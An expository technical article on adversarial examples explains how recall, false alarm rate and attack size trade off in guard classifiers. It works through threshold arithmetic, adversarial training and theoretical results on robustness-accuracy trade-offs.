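# Why defences against adversarial examples trade recall, false alarms and attack size against one another

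## Recall, false alarms and attack size: what they measure and how the threshold links them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers serve as guards: they check emails for spam, program files for malware, medical scans for tumours, camera frames for pedestrians and chat messages for requests for weapons instructions. Such a classifier faces two kinds of input. A harmful input is one that it should flag, and a normal input is one that it should let pass. (A pedestrian is not harmful in the ordinary sense, but the car must notice her, and one word for all these cases saves trouble.)

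People who send harmful inputs often have a reason to disguise them. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed at the MIT Spam Conference that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a junk email to get it past another filter. Ten years later Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading neural network misclassify photographs it had classified correctly, by changing the pixels so slightly that a person could usually see no difference. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

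To judge a defence, a reader needs to know how much of the harmful material the classifier catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much an attacker must do to get past it. Changing the threshold changes all three, so a reader who sees only two of the figures cannot tell a better classifier from one that is simply set to flag more.

### Scores and thresholds

A guard classifier usually computes a score s(x) for an input x, higher for inputs that look more harmful, and flags x when the score exceeds a threshold t. Training produces the scoring function. The operator picks t afterwards and can change it in a second. Two rates follow from the choice, and testers measure both on clean inputs, meaning inputs that no attacker has altered:

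clean recall = P(s(X) > t) for a random harmful input X

false alarm rate = P(s(X) > t) for a random normal input X

Recall is also called the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate is also called the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold t raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible t. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, whereas a better scoring function raises the whole curve.

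Much of the research on defences uses image collections such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. No class is the harmful one, and there is no threshold to set. Researchers using these collections report accuracy, the share of all inputs the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together as errors. This matters little when telling frogs from lorries, but for a malware detector the two errors have very different consequences.

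### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example of x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. D measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

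The budget is part of a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals can be one-sided. For example, the owner of a malware detector worries about malicious files that pass as benign, but hardly at all about harmless files made to look malicious. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers have since Kerckhoffs in 1883, that the attacker knows the design and lacks only the keys. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and they regard tests without one as "of very limited utility".

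The field has been criticised most for its usual assumptions about attackers' capabilities. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that shared one set of rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some mathematical norm, and wins if the classifier errs. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible to humans, and found none. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer writes the message from scratch. A malware author can rewrite anything as long as the program still works, and gains nothing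 by altering only a few of the features the detector extracts.

Norms are also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change in every common norm. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the strongest defence then available for handwritten digits, which its designers had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence failed on every image when attackers could change background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit legible. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model.

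Their simplest attack is the "test set attack", in which the adversary submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence with a nonzero error rate on clean inputs is open to this attack, and many of the defences they reviewed had raised that rate, which made the classifier more vulnerable to it.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with part of it. He pointed out that an error which an attacker can easily find and repeat at will matters more than its frequency in a random sample suggests. He also argued that it is too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. If attackers have altered a share p of the inputs, a defence raises overall accuracy once p/(1 − p) exceeds the clean accuracy it loses divided by the robust accuracy it gains. For one 2018 defence the break-even point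 was 7.1%, assuming that attackers used the threat model in question and could do no better than the ten-step attack in the test.

Carlini and colleagues defended the norms on narrower grounds. They conceded that a classifier that resists small changes may still fail against real attackers, but argued that one that doesn't resist them will almost certainly fail. Norm-bounded attacks can therefore justify rejecting a defence, but not accepting one. The argument would be stronger if defences could pass this test without getting worse in other respects, and evidence on trade-offs is needed to establish whether they can.

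### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked inputs. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) still counts it among the main effective defences in practice. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that is large when the classifier's answer is badly wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

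min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the true class of x, δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the training program alternates between them. For each batch of inputs, it first runs projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change in S, steps in a direction that raises the loss, moves back into S if the step left it, and repeats. The program then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

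PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

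The formula fixes the set S in advance, so training aims at one attack size. It also averages over both classes, so part of a guard classifier's training goes into protecting normal inputs against changes that would make them look harmful, which few attackers want to make. The formula omits the threshold and the false alarm rate, which matter as much for a guard as the terms it includes.

### Units of attack size

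The attack size of a harmful input is the smallest change, or the least effort, an attacker needs to get it past the classifier. Researchers measure it in several units, which fall into two families.

| Unit | What it counts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | the largest change to any single pixel or feature | change to the input |
| L2 norm | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | change to the input |
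| Features changed (L0 norm) | how many features differ, by whatever amount | change to the input |
| Bytes added | the length of the material added to a file | change to the input |
| Patch area | the part of a picture that a sticker or printed patch covers | change to the input |
| Queries | how many times the attacker consults the classifier | effort |
| Human hours | the time a person spends on finding a way through | effort |

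A large change to an input can take less effort than a small one. The random line across a digit is a large change that takes about six queries, while a change that nobody can see may take thousands. The word "query" has two meanings. For an attacker outside the system, it means an input submitted, with the risk that the operator notices. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for forward and backward passes through a model on the tester's own machine. It allows its combinations of attacks 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 of these passes, so the query count measures computation.

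Even within the first family, the units do not convert at a fixed rate. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞, about eight steps on a brightness scale of 256, and 0.5 in L2. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) works out when such differences matter. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, s(x) = w·x + b, an input's distance from the threshold is (s(x) − t)/‖w‖₂ in L2 and (s(x) − t)/‖w‖₁ in L∞, so switching norms only rescales the distances. If the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's answer changes) is curved, switching norms can also reorder the inputs, because points equally far from the boundary in L2 can be at quite different distances in L∞.

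### The robust recall curve

Let d(x) be the attack size of a harmful input x, that is, the size of the smallest change δ for which s(x + δ) ≤ t. If the classifier misses x to begin with, the attacker has nothing to do and d(x) = 0. Robust recall at budget ε is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier still flags after the best attack within that budget:

R(ε) = P(d(X) > ε)

R(0) is clean recall, the share of positives that the classifier flags when the attacker has no budget. The curve never rises as ε grows. Scionis and colleagues plot the same curve for accuracy over all classes, so its value at zero is clean accuracy.

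Göpfert and colleagues distinguish two curves that plot error against attack size. Their robustness curve includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Their margin curve counts only inputs whose answer the attacker can change, so it starts at zero for every classifier. A guard classifier needs the robustness curve, because malware that gets past the detector does the same damage whether or not somebody disguised it.

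The area under R(ε) is the mean attack size. For any quantity X that is never negative,

X = ∫₀^∞ 1[X > ε] dε

since the bracket equals 1 until ε reaches X and 0 from then on. Taking the average of both sides gives

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > ε) dε

and with d(X) in place of X the right-hand side is the area under the robust recall curve. Take four malicious files that need 0, 1, 2 and 5 kilobytes of padding to slip through. Their mean attack size is 2. The curve stands at 3/4 from 0 to 1 kilobyte, at 1/2 from 1 to 2 and at 1/4 from 2 to 5, and the area is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.

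The mean has to include the missed file, which counts as zero. Without it, the mean would be 2.67 and would no longer equal the area. Averages that leave out missed files can make a classifier look stronger because it catches less. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) follows the same convention for a related measure, assigning a misclassified image a tolerated noise level of zero.

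Two other common statistics can be calculated from the same curve. The median attack size is the budget at which R falls to one half. The attack success rate is the share of previously flagged inputs that get through after the attack, or 1 − R(ε)/R(0). Because this rate is relative to clean recall, it can make a worse classifier look safer. A classifier with 90% clean recall and 60% robust recall has an attack success rate of 33%. One with 60% and 45% has a lower rate, 25%, even though it catches fewer harmful inputs both with and without an attack.

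Usually no one can compute d(x) exactly for a large network. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 3 proves only that d(x) is at most 3, so a curve measured with attacks lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a classifier look robust. A certificate gives a lower bound on d(x) by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a given input. As Carlini and colleagues note, it covers only the inputs for which someone has computed it.

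A single point on the curve is a risky summary of a defence, because the curves of different defences can cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had hardened in four different ways. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error of the four, 38%, compared with 43% for a network trained with robust loss. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had the highest error, 92%, and the robust-loss network had the lowest, 73%. All the budgets they compared were within the range that papers normally use, yet 12 of the 22 conference papers they checked gave results for only one budget. Rankings still depended on the budget in a later study by Scionis and colleagues, where 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places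 when the L2 budget was varied.

Clean accuracy is the point at ε = 0 on the curve of accuracy against attack size, so if one model is more accurate on clean inputs and another is more accurate under attack, their curves cross. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests reading the conflict between accuracy and robustness this way, with each model the most robust at a different attack size. This view is helpful, but it does not explain why one model cannot be best at both sizes.

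The area under R(ε) avoids the choice of a single ε. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes this measure for accuracy, up to some largest budget, by analogy with the area under the ROC curve. But an ROC curve varies the threshold t rather than the budget ε. A guard classifier's robust recall depends on both, so the tester must fix t before plotting recall against ε. The natural way to set t is by the false alarm rate.

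### What moving the threshold does

Suppose that the scores of normal and harmful inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 3, both with standard deviation 1. Suppose also that each unit of change lets the attacker lower the score by one unit. The attack size of a flagged input is then its margin, the distance from its score down to the threshold t, and robust recall is R(ε) = Φ(3 − t − ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

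| Threshold | False alarm rate | Clean recall | Median attack size | Mean attack size (misses as zero) | Robust recall at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 0 | 0.36 | 14% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 37% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 1.36 | 1.40 | 64% |

The second and third rows use the same classifier with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold by 0.69 raises recall from 75% to 91% and doubles the median attack size. Recall rises because harmful inputs that scored just below the threshold are now above it. Attack size rises because an attack must now lower the scores of inputs that were already above the threshold by more to get them under it. Only the false alarm rate gets worse, rising from 1% to 5%. In the top row, the classifier misses more than half of the harmful inputs even without an attack, so the median attack size is zero.

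A false alarm rate of 5% is high when harm is rare, as it is in most of the places where guard classifiers work. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are harmful. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier flags about 10,000 normal inputs and 75 harmful ones, so a reviewer finds one real case in every 134 alarms. If each check takes two minutes, the false alarms alone take more than 330 hours. At 5%, there are about 50,000 false alarms and 91 catches, which is some 2,500 more false alarms for each additional catch. An operator who cannot review that many must lower the rate, perhaps to 0.1%. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms, but only 46 catches, and the defence withstands only smaller attacks. The number of false alarms that people can tolerate therefore sets the threshold, which limits both recall and attack size.

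A real defence changes the scoring function, and we can check it with the same arithmetic. Suppose retraining makes the score half as sensitive, so the attacker needs two units of change to lower it by one, but also blurs the classes a little, so harmful scores average 2.5 instead of 3. At the old threshold of 2.33, with false alarms still at 1%, clean recall drops from 75% to 57%. Mean attack size rises from 0.82 to 0.98, and robust recall at a budget of 2 rises from 9% to 20%. (The median attack size falls from 0.67 to 0.34, because the new classifier has lower recall than the old one until the budget ε reaches 1.) Given this trade-off, the break-even rule implies that an operator who expects attacks of size 2 should prefer the new classifier only if attackers disguise more than about 62% of the harmful inputs.

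Now suppose the tester reports the new classifier at a threshold of 1.64 and the old one at 2.33. The new one has 81% recall against 75%, and a mean attack size of 1.94 against 0.82, so it looks better on both measures. Its false alarm rate is also five times as high, which those four numbers don't show.

To compare two classifiers fairly, the tester first sets each threshold separately, so that both classifiers raise false alarms on the same share of the same normal inputs. The tester then attacks both with the same harmful inputs, including those that one of them misses, and records every miss as an attack size of zero. If the tester used only the inputs that each classifier had caught, the average attack size for the classifier with lower recall could leave out the hard cases.

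## Proofs that robustness can cost recall or raise false alarms

A fair comparison can show that one defence lowers recall at a given false alarm rate, but not whether a better defence would have avoided the loss. Ruling that out requires a proof about every possible classifier, which must make assumptions about the data and the attacker. Several theorists have given such proofs since 2018. Most allow the classifier unlimited data, so the losses they establish are inherent in the problem. Whether a proof applies to a real detector depends on its assumptions, usually on one in particular.

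### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known proof. It uses an invented source of data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000, η might be 0.03.

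A single weak feature barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the average of all of them helps a lot because averaging shrinks the noise to 1/√d. Once η reaches 3/√d, the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone if p = 0.95.

The attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06 in the example. This can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as they would in an input of the other class. The strong feature keeps its sign, because flipping it would take a change of more than 1. The attack cuts the accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features from over 99% to under 1%.

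Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The proof matches attacked inputs with clean ones. Suppose an input of class +1 has a correct strong feature. After the attack, its strong feature still points to +1, but its weak features point to −1. A clean input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature looks the same, so the classifier must give both the same label, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Clean inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of the clean data can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore correctly classifies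 at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs. Those make up 95% of the attacked data, so they contribute at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to accuracy under attack. To classify the other 5% of attacked inputs correctly, the classifier would have to misclassify clean inputs whose strong feature is correct. Such clean inputs are far more common, so allowing the 1% of errors to fall on them would add less accuracy under attack.

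The limit is tight at δ = 1 − p, where a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% thus raises the maximum robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect and on the attacker being able to reverse all the weak features at once. If p were 1, one classifier could have perfect standard and robust accuracy. To test whether real data resemble this model, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the class, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a cutoff that depended on ε. An ordinarily trained classifier that used only the few best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. These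 findings fit the model, though fives and sevens are an easy case and the classifiers were linear.

The same matching argument shows that a guard classifier's false alarm rate limits its recall under attack. Let +1 mean harmful, and suppose attackers alter only harmful inputs. Most attacked harmful inputs then look like the 5% of normal inputs that have a misleading strong feature. If the guard flags 1% of all normal inputs, it can flag at most a fifth of that 5%, so it catches at most 19% of attacked harmful inputs, however high its clean recall. In general, robust recall is at most p/(1 − p) times the false alarm rate. To catch 95% of harmful inputs under attack, the guard must flag at least 5% of normal inputs.

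In this version, clean recall doesn't have to fall. The guard can flag an input whenever either the weak features or the strong feature indicate harm, which catches nearly all clean harmful inputs and 95% of attacked ones. The only drawback is more false alarms, and an operator who can't tolerate them has to give up most of the robustness.

### The best test at a fixed false alarm rate

The likelihood ratio of an input x is the probability density of x among harmful inputs divided by its density among normal ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags x when this ratio exceeds a threshold has the highest possible recall for its false alarm rate.

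Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and feature i has mean 0 in normal inputs and mean μᵢ > 0 in harmful ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then μ·x − ‖μ‖₂²/2, so the best test without an attacker compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, giving feature i weight μᵢ.

Now let an attacker change each feature of a harmful input by up to ε. Against a test with weights w, the best attack lowers every positively weighted feature by ε and raises every negatively weighted one, so the score falls by ε‖w‖₁. The score's standard deviation is ‖w‖₂. If z is the threshold in standard deviations above the normal mean (2.33 for a false alarm rate of 1%), robust recall is

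R(ε) = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂ − z)

The defender wants to make the fraction as large as possible. Negative weights only hurt, and with non-negative weights the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). A feature with μᵢ below ε contributes a negative amount, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. The robust weights are therefore

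wᵢ ∝ max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

No nonlinear test has higher robust recall. An attacker who subtracts the smaller of μᵢ and ε from each feature leaves the harmful inputs normally distributed with means max(μᵢ − ε, 0). This weighted sum is the best test against that attack, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved the corresponding result for two equally common classes that are both under attack. Because the attacker can push the classes towards each other, a budget of ε is enough to make their means equal on any feature where they differ by up to 2ε. When only harmful inputs are attacked, the same budget removes differences of up to ε.

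Robust weights can discard a lot of useful information. Suppose one feature has mean 2, a hundred others have mean 0.3, and ε = 0.3. The robust weights then ignore all hundred weak features.

| Weights | False alarm rate | Clean recall | Robust recall at ε = 0.3 | Median attack size | Mean attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Robust | 1% | 37% | 27% | 0 | 0.26 |
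| Ordinary | 24% | 99.8% | 59% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Robust | 24% | 90% | 84% | 1.28 | 1.33 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the robust weights raise robust recall from 8% to 27% but cut clean recall from 90% to 37%. By the break-even rule, they catch more harmful inputs overall only if attackers disguise more than about 74% of them. Lowering the threshold restores clean recall to 90% but raises the false alarm rate to about 24%. At that rate, the ordinary weights would catch nearly every clean harmful input.

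The two averages of attack size give conflicting results for this defence, as they did for the retrained classifier with the less sensitive score. At 1% false alarms, the median falls from 0.14 to zero, while the mean rises from 0.15 to 0.26 because the inputs that the robust test still catches have become much harder to disguise. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the mean could present the robust weights as a 72% improvement, and one that reported only the median could say that they destroy the detector's robustness. The robust recall curves cross at a budget of about 0.20, where each test catches 30%.

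The ordinary test is fragile because it draws a little evidence from each of many features. A change of 0.01 in every feature lowers its standardised score by 0.089, but lowers the robust test's score by only 0.01. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) states more generally that the ordinary test is least vulnerable when ‖μ‖₁ is small relative to ‖μ‖₂, that is, when a few features account for most of the difference between the classes.

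In this example, robust recall can't exceed 27% at 1% false alarms, but a guard with slightly lower robust recall can avoid most of the fall in clean recall from 90% to 37%. It can run both the ordinary and the robust test, each with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and flag an input if either test does. The combined false alarm rate is then at most 1%. Clean recall is at least 85%, which the ordinary test reaches alone, and robust recall is at least 19%, which the robust test reaches alone. The robust weights work best against an attacker who always uses the full budget, but they ignore information that would help when nobody attacks.

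Puranik and colleagues similarly criticise worst-case tests and propose a systematic alternative. For each class, their test estimates the change that an attacker with budget ε would most plausibly have made to an input from that class, subtracts it, and measures how well the result fits the class. It then chooses the class that fits better. As the number of features grows, the test's performance under the worst attack approaches that of the worst-case test, and in simulations it did better than the worst-case test against weaker attacks. Their analysis assumes that the two classes are equally common and that both are attacked, so it doesn't show how the test performs at a low, fixed false alarm rate.

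### Inputs missed and inputs barely caught

A defence can fail on an attacked input because it would have misclassified the input anyway, or because it classified the clean input correctly but with too little margin. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on the sum of the two, with a setting that controls the weight of the boundary term.

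Applied to harmful inputs alone, the split explains the worked example. At 1% false alarms, attackers get 92% of harmful inputs past the ordinary weights. The test misses 10 points of that 92 even without an attack, and it catches the other 82 by too small a margin to withstand one. Attackers get 73% past the robust weights, and the test misses 63 points of that 73 even without an attack. An operator who saw only the two totals would not know that the defence had mostly replaced small-margin catches with misses.

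The equation holds for any data because it only sorts errors into two groups. It therefore doesn't prove a trade-off, since both terms could fall together. Zhang and colleagues show a trade-off with an example. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε that belong alternately to the two classes. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has zero natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip of the other class. A classifier that labels every point positive has 50% natural error and 50% robust error, which is the lowest robust error possible.

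A classifier that always answers "positive" would be absurd as a guard because it flags every normal input, even though it has perfect recall and cannot be evaded. It scores best here because robust error counts both kinds of mistake equally and half of all inputs in the example are harmful. The result also depends on the classes alternating at exactly the scale of the attack, so that from any input an attacker can reach one that truly belongs to the other class.

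### Pairs of inputs that no classifier can separate

Strips are an extreme case of overlap. Bhagoji and colleagues showed how to calculate the minimum error that overlap causes in any classifier, for any two classes and attack budget.

Suppose an attacker can change both a harmful and a normal input by up to ε, and the two lie within 2ε of each other. The attacker can then move both to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The calculation forms as many such pairs as possible, using each input at most once. If 10 harmful and 10 normal inputs yield six pairs, every classifier makes at least six errors on the 20 inputs under attack, a robust error of at least 30%.

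For whole distributions, pairing harmful inputs with normal ones is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another with the smallest average penalty. Here a pair's penalty is 0 if the attacker can make the two inputs indistinguishable, and 1 otherwise. If C is the smallest average penalty, no classifier can have a robust error below (1 − C)/2. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier attains this lower bound if it may take any form. In the small example, C is 0.4. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same mathematics and the geometry of high-dimensional data to derive further bounds.

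The argument needs a small change when only harmful inputs are attacked. The attacker must then move the harmful input all the way to the normal one, so a pair counts only if its two inputs lie within ε of each other. A guard that flags a harmful input after every possible attack must also flag its normal partner. If m is the share of harmful inputs that have a partner, robust recall is therefore at most the false alarm rate plus 1 − m. With 60% of harmful inputs paired and 1% false alarms, it can't exceed 41%. At low false alarm rates, this limit can be far above the true maximum. In the worked example with the hundred weak features, the limit is about 61%, while the true maximum, given by the likelihood ratio, is 27%.

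Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the bound for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They used L2 budgets because the classes were so far apart under L∞ budgets that the bounds were of little interest. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than the bound, so overlap among the sampled images cannot explain all of their errors. The gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10, and training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for the digits, 4.8 for the clothing and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. But a larger sample would contain closer pairs, so the bound for all images of the two classes may be higher than the bound for these 4,000.

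The bound limits only robust accuracy. A trade-off also requires the best classifier under attack to differ from the best classifier without an attack.

### When the best classifier changes with the attack

Bhagoji and colleagues worked out when this trade-off occurs for two normal distributions with the same covariance. If the attacker's norm matches the shape of the data, one classifier is best at every budget, so there is no trade-off. In the worked example, the features have equal variances, so each class forms a round cloud, but an L∞ budget allows changes within a cube. This mismatch causes the trade-off. If the attacker had an L2 budget instead, the best attack would lower the score of every weighted sum by ε standard deviations. The ordinary weights would then be best at every budget, for both clean and attacked inputs.

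An L2 budget also creates a trade-off when the features have unequal variances. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind chat models) that learns a new classification task from labelled examples in its input. Even with infinitely many training tasks and examples per task, adversarial training leaves the transformer's clean accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible whenever ε is positive and the difference between the class means has components along directions with at least two different variances. If all those variances are equal, adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy.

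The formula for the best classifier explains the loss. With independent features of variance λᵢ and class means at μᵢ and −μᵢ, the best weights under attack are

wᵢ = μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. An ordinary classifier gives large weights to features with little noise, even when their means differ only slightly. An attacker can push exactly these features across cheaply, and adding τ to the denominator takes their advantage away.

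In an example with two features, one has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 20, which give 98.7% accuracy on clean inputs but only 0.5% under an L2 attack of size 0.54. For an attack of that size, τ equals 1 and the robust weights are 0.5 and about 0.2. These weights lower clean accuracy to 86% and raise accuracy under the attack to 69%.

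The assumption of normal distributions matters because it makes a weighted sum the best classifier and lets one number, τ, describe the effect of the attack. Kumano also trained more realistic transformers on image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another image collection, clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points, less than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The direction of these changes agrees with the theorem, but the networks learned from finite data, so the losses in clean accuracy may have other causes.

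### When harm is rare

All the calculations so far either assumed equally common classes or fixed the false alarm rate. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifiers for two and three normally distributed classes of any relative size. They found that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy grows as the classes become more unequal in size. Harmful inputs are usually rare, so guards seem likely to face a larger conflict than they would with equally common classes.

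A small calculation shows one way the effect can arise. Suppose again that normal scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Attackers can move any score by 0.5 in either direction. If the classes are equally common, a threshold of 1.5 gives the fewest errors both with and without the attack, so there is no conflict. If only 10% of inputs are harmful, the best threshold rises from 2.23 without the attack to 2.60 with it, and using the higher threshold lowers clean recall from 78% to 66%. If only 1% are harmful, the same change in approach lowers clean recall from 49% to 21%.

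The threshold rises because the attack brings the two classes closer together, which weakens the evidence for either class. A classifier that minimises its total number of errors then gives more weight to the fact that most inputs are normal. Its false alarm rate also falls, from 1.3% to 0.5% when 10% of inputs are harmful.

The scoring function never changes in this calculation, so the whole loss of recall comes from choosing the threshold for overall accuracy. An operator who set the threshold by the false alarm rate would avoid this loss. A trade-off in the weights, as in the example with the hundred weak features, would remain even at a fixed false alarm rate.

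### Small changes that alter the true class

The proofs about strong and weak features assume that an attack does not change an input's true class. This cannot always hold when the attack budget is large enough. For example, overwriting a few bytes of a ransomware program so that its encryption code never runs makes the file harmless. A detector that ignores every change of that size will still flag the harmless file.

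In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to this conflict. A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the true class has stayed the same, or too insensitive, keeping its answer when the true class has changed. Training it to keep its answer under all changes up to size ε reduces the first error, but causes the second wherever an input of the other class lies within ε of the original.

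If a guard lets a normal input pass, then every harmful input within distance r of it has an attack size of at most r, because the attacker can turn the harmful input into the normal one. A guard must therefore raise false alarms to make a harmful input's attack size larger than its distance from the nearest normal input. The resulting normal input may be of no use to the attacker, as with the disarmed ransomware, but it still counts as a successful attack if the attacker's budget is stated only as a distance.

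This limit matters only if normal and harmful inputs lie close together relative to the budget. Zhang and colleagues designed their strips to meet that condition. The budgets researchers use for images are usually much smaller than the distance between classes, but some are borderline. In an appendix, Tsipras and colleagues list the larger budgets they used to produce visibly altered pictures and say that changes of this size can change the true class. For handwritten digits, the listed L∞ budget is 0.3, the same as they used for adversarial training.

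### How far robust training moves the boundary

Most of these theorems show that a loss exists at some attack budget. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how large the loss can be when the budget is small. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error possible given exact knowledge of the distributions, with the robust classifier, which has the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε. They measure how far apart the two classifiers' regions for the same class can be, using the largest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other, within a bounded part of the input space.

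They prove that this distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. So the robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks. An earlier bound by two of the three had the form ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. That bound is almost useless in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, it is 0.999 at ε = 8/255.

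The example with the hundred weak features behaves in the same way. Switching to the robust weights lowers clean recall by less than a tenth of a percentage point at ε = 0.03, from 90% to 87% at 0.15, and from 90% to 37% at 0.3. The loss stays small until ε approaches the size of the differences that the classifier relies on, and then it rises steeply. The gain at ε = 0.03 is also small, because the ordinary weights already catch 84% of attacked inputs and the robust weights catch less than a tenth of a point more.

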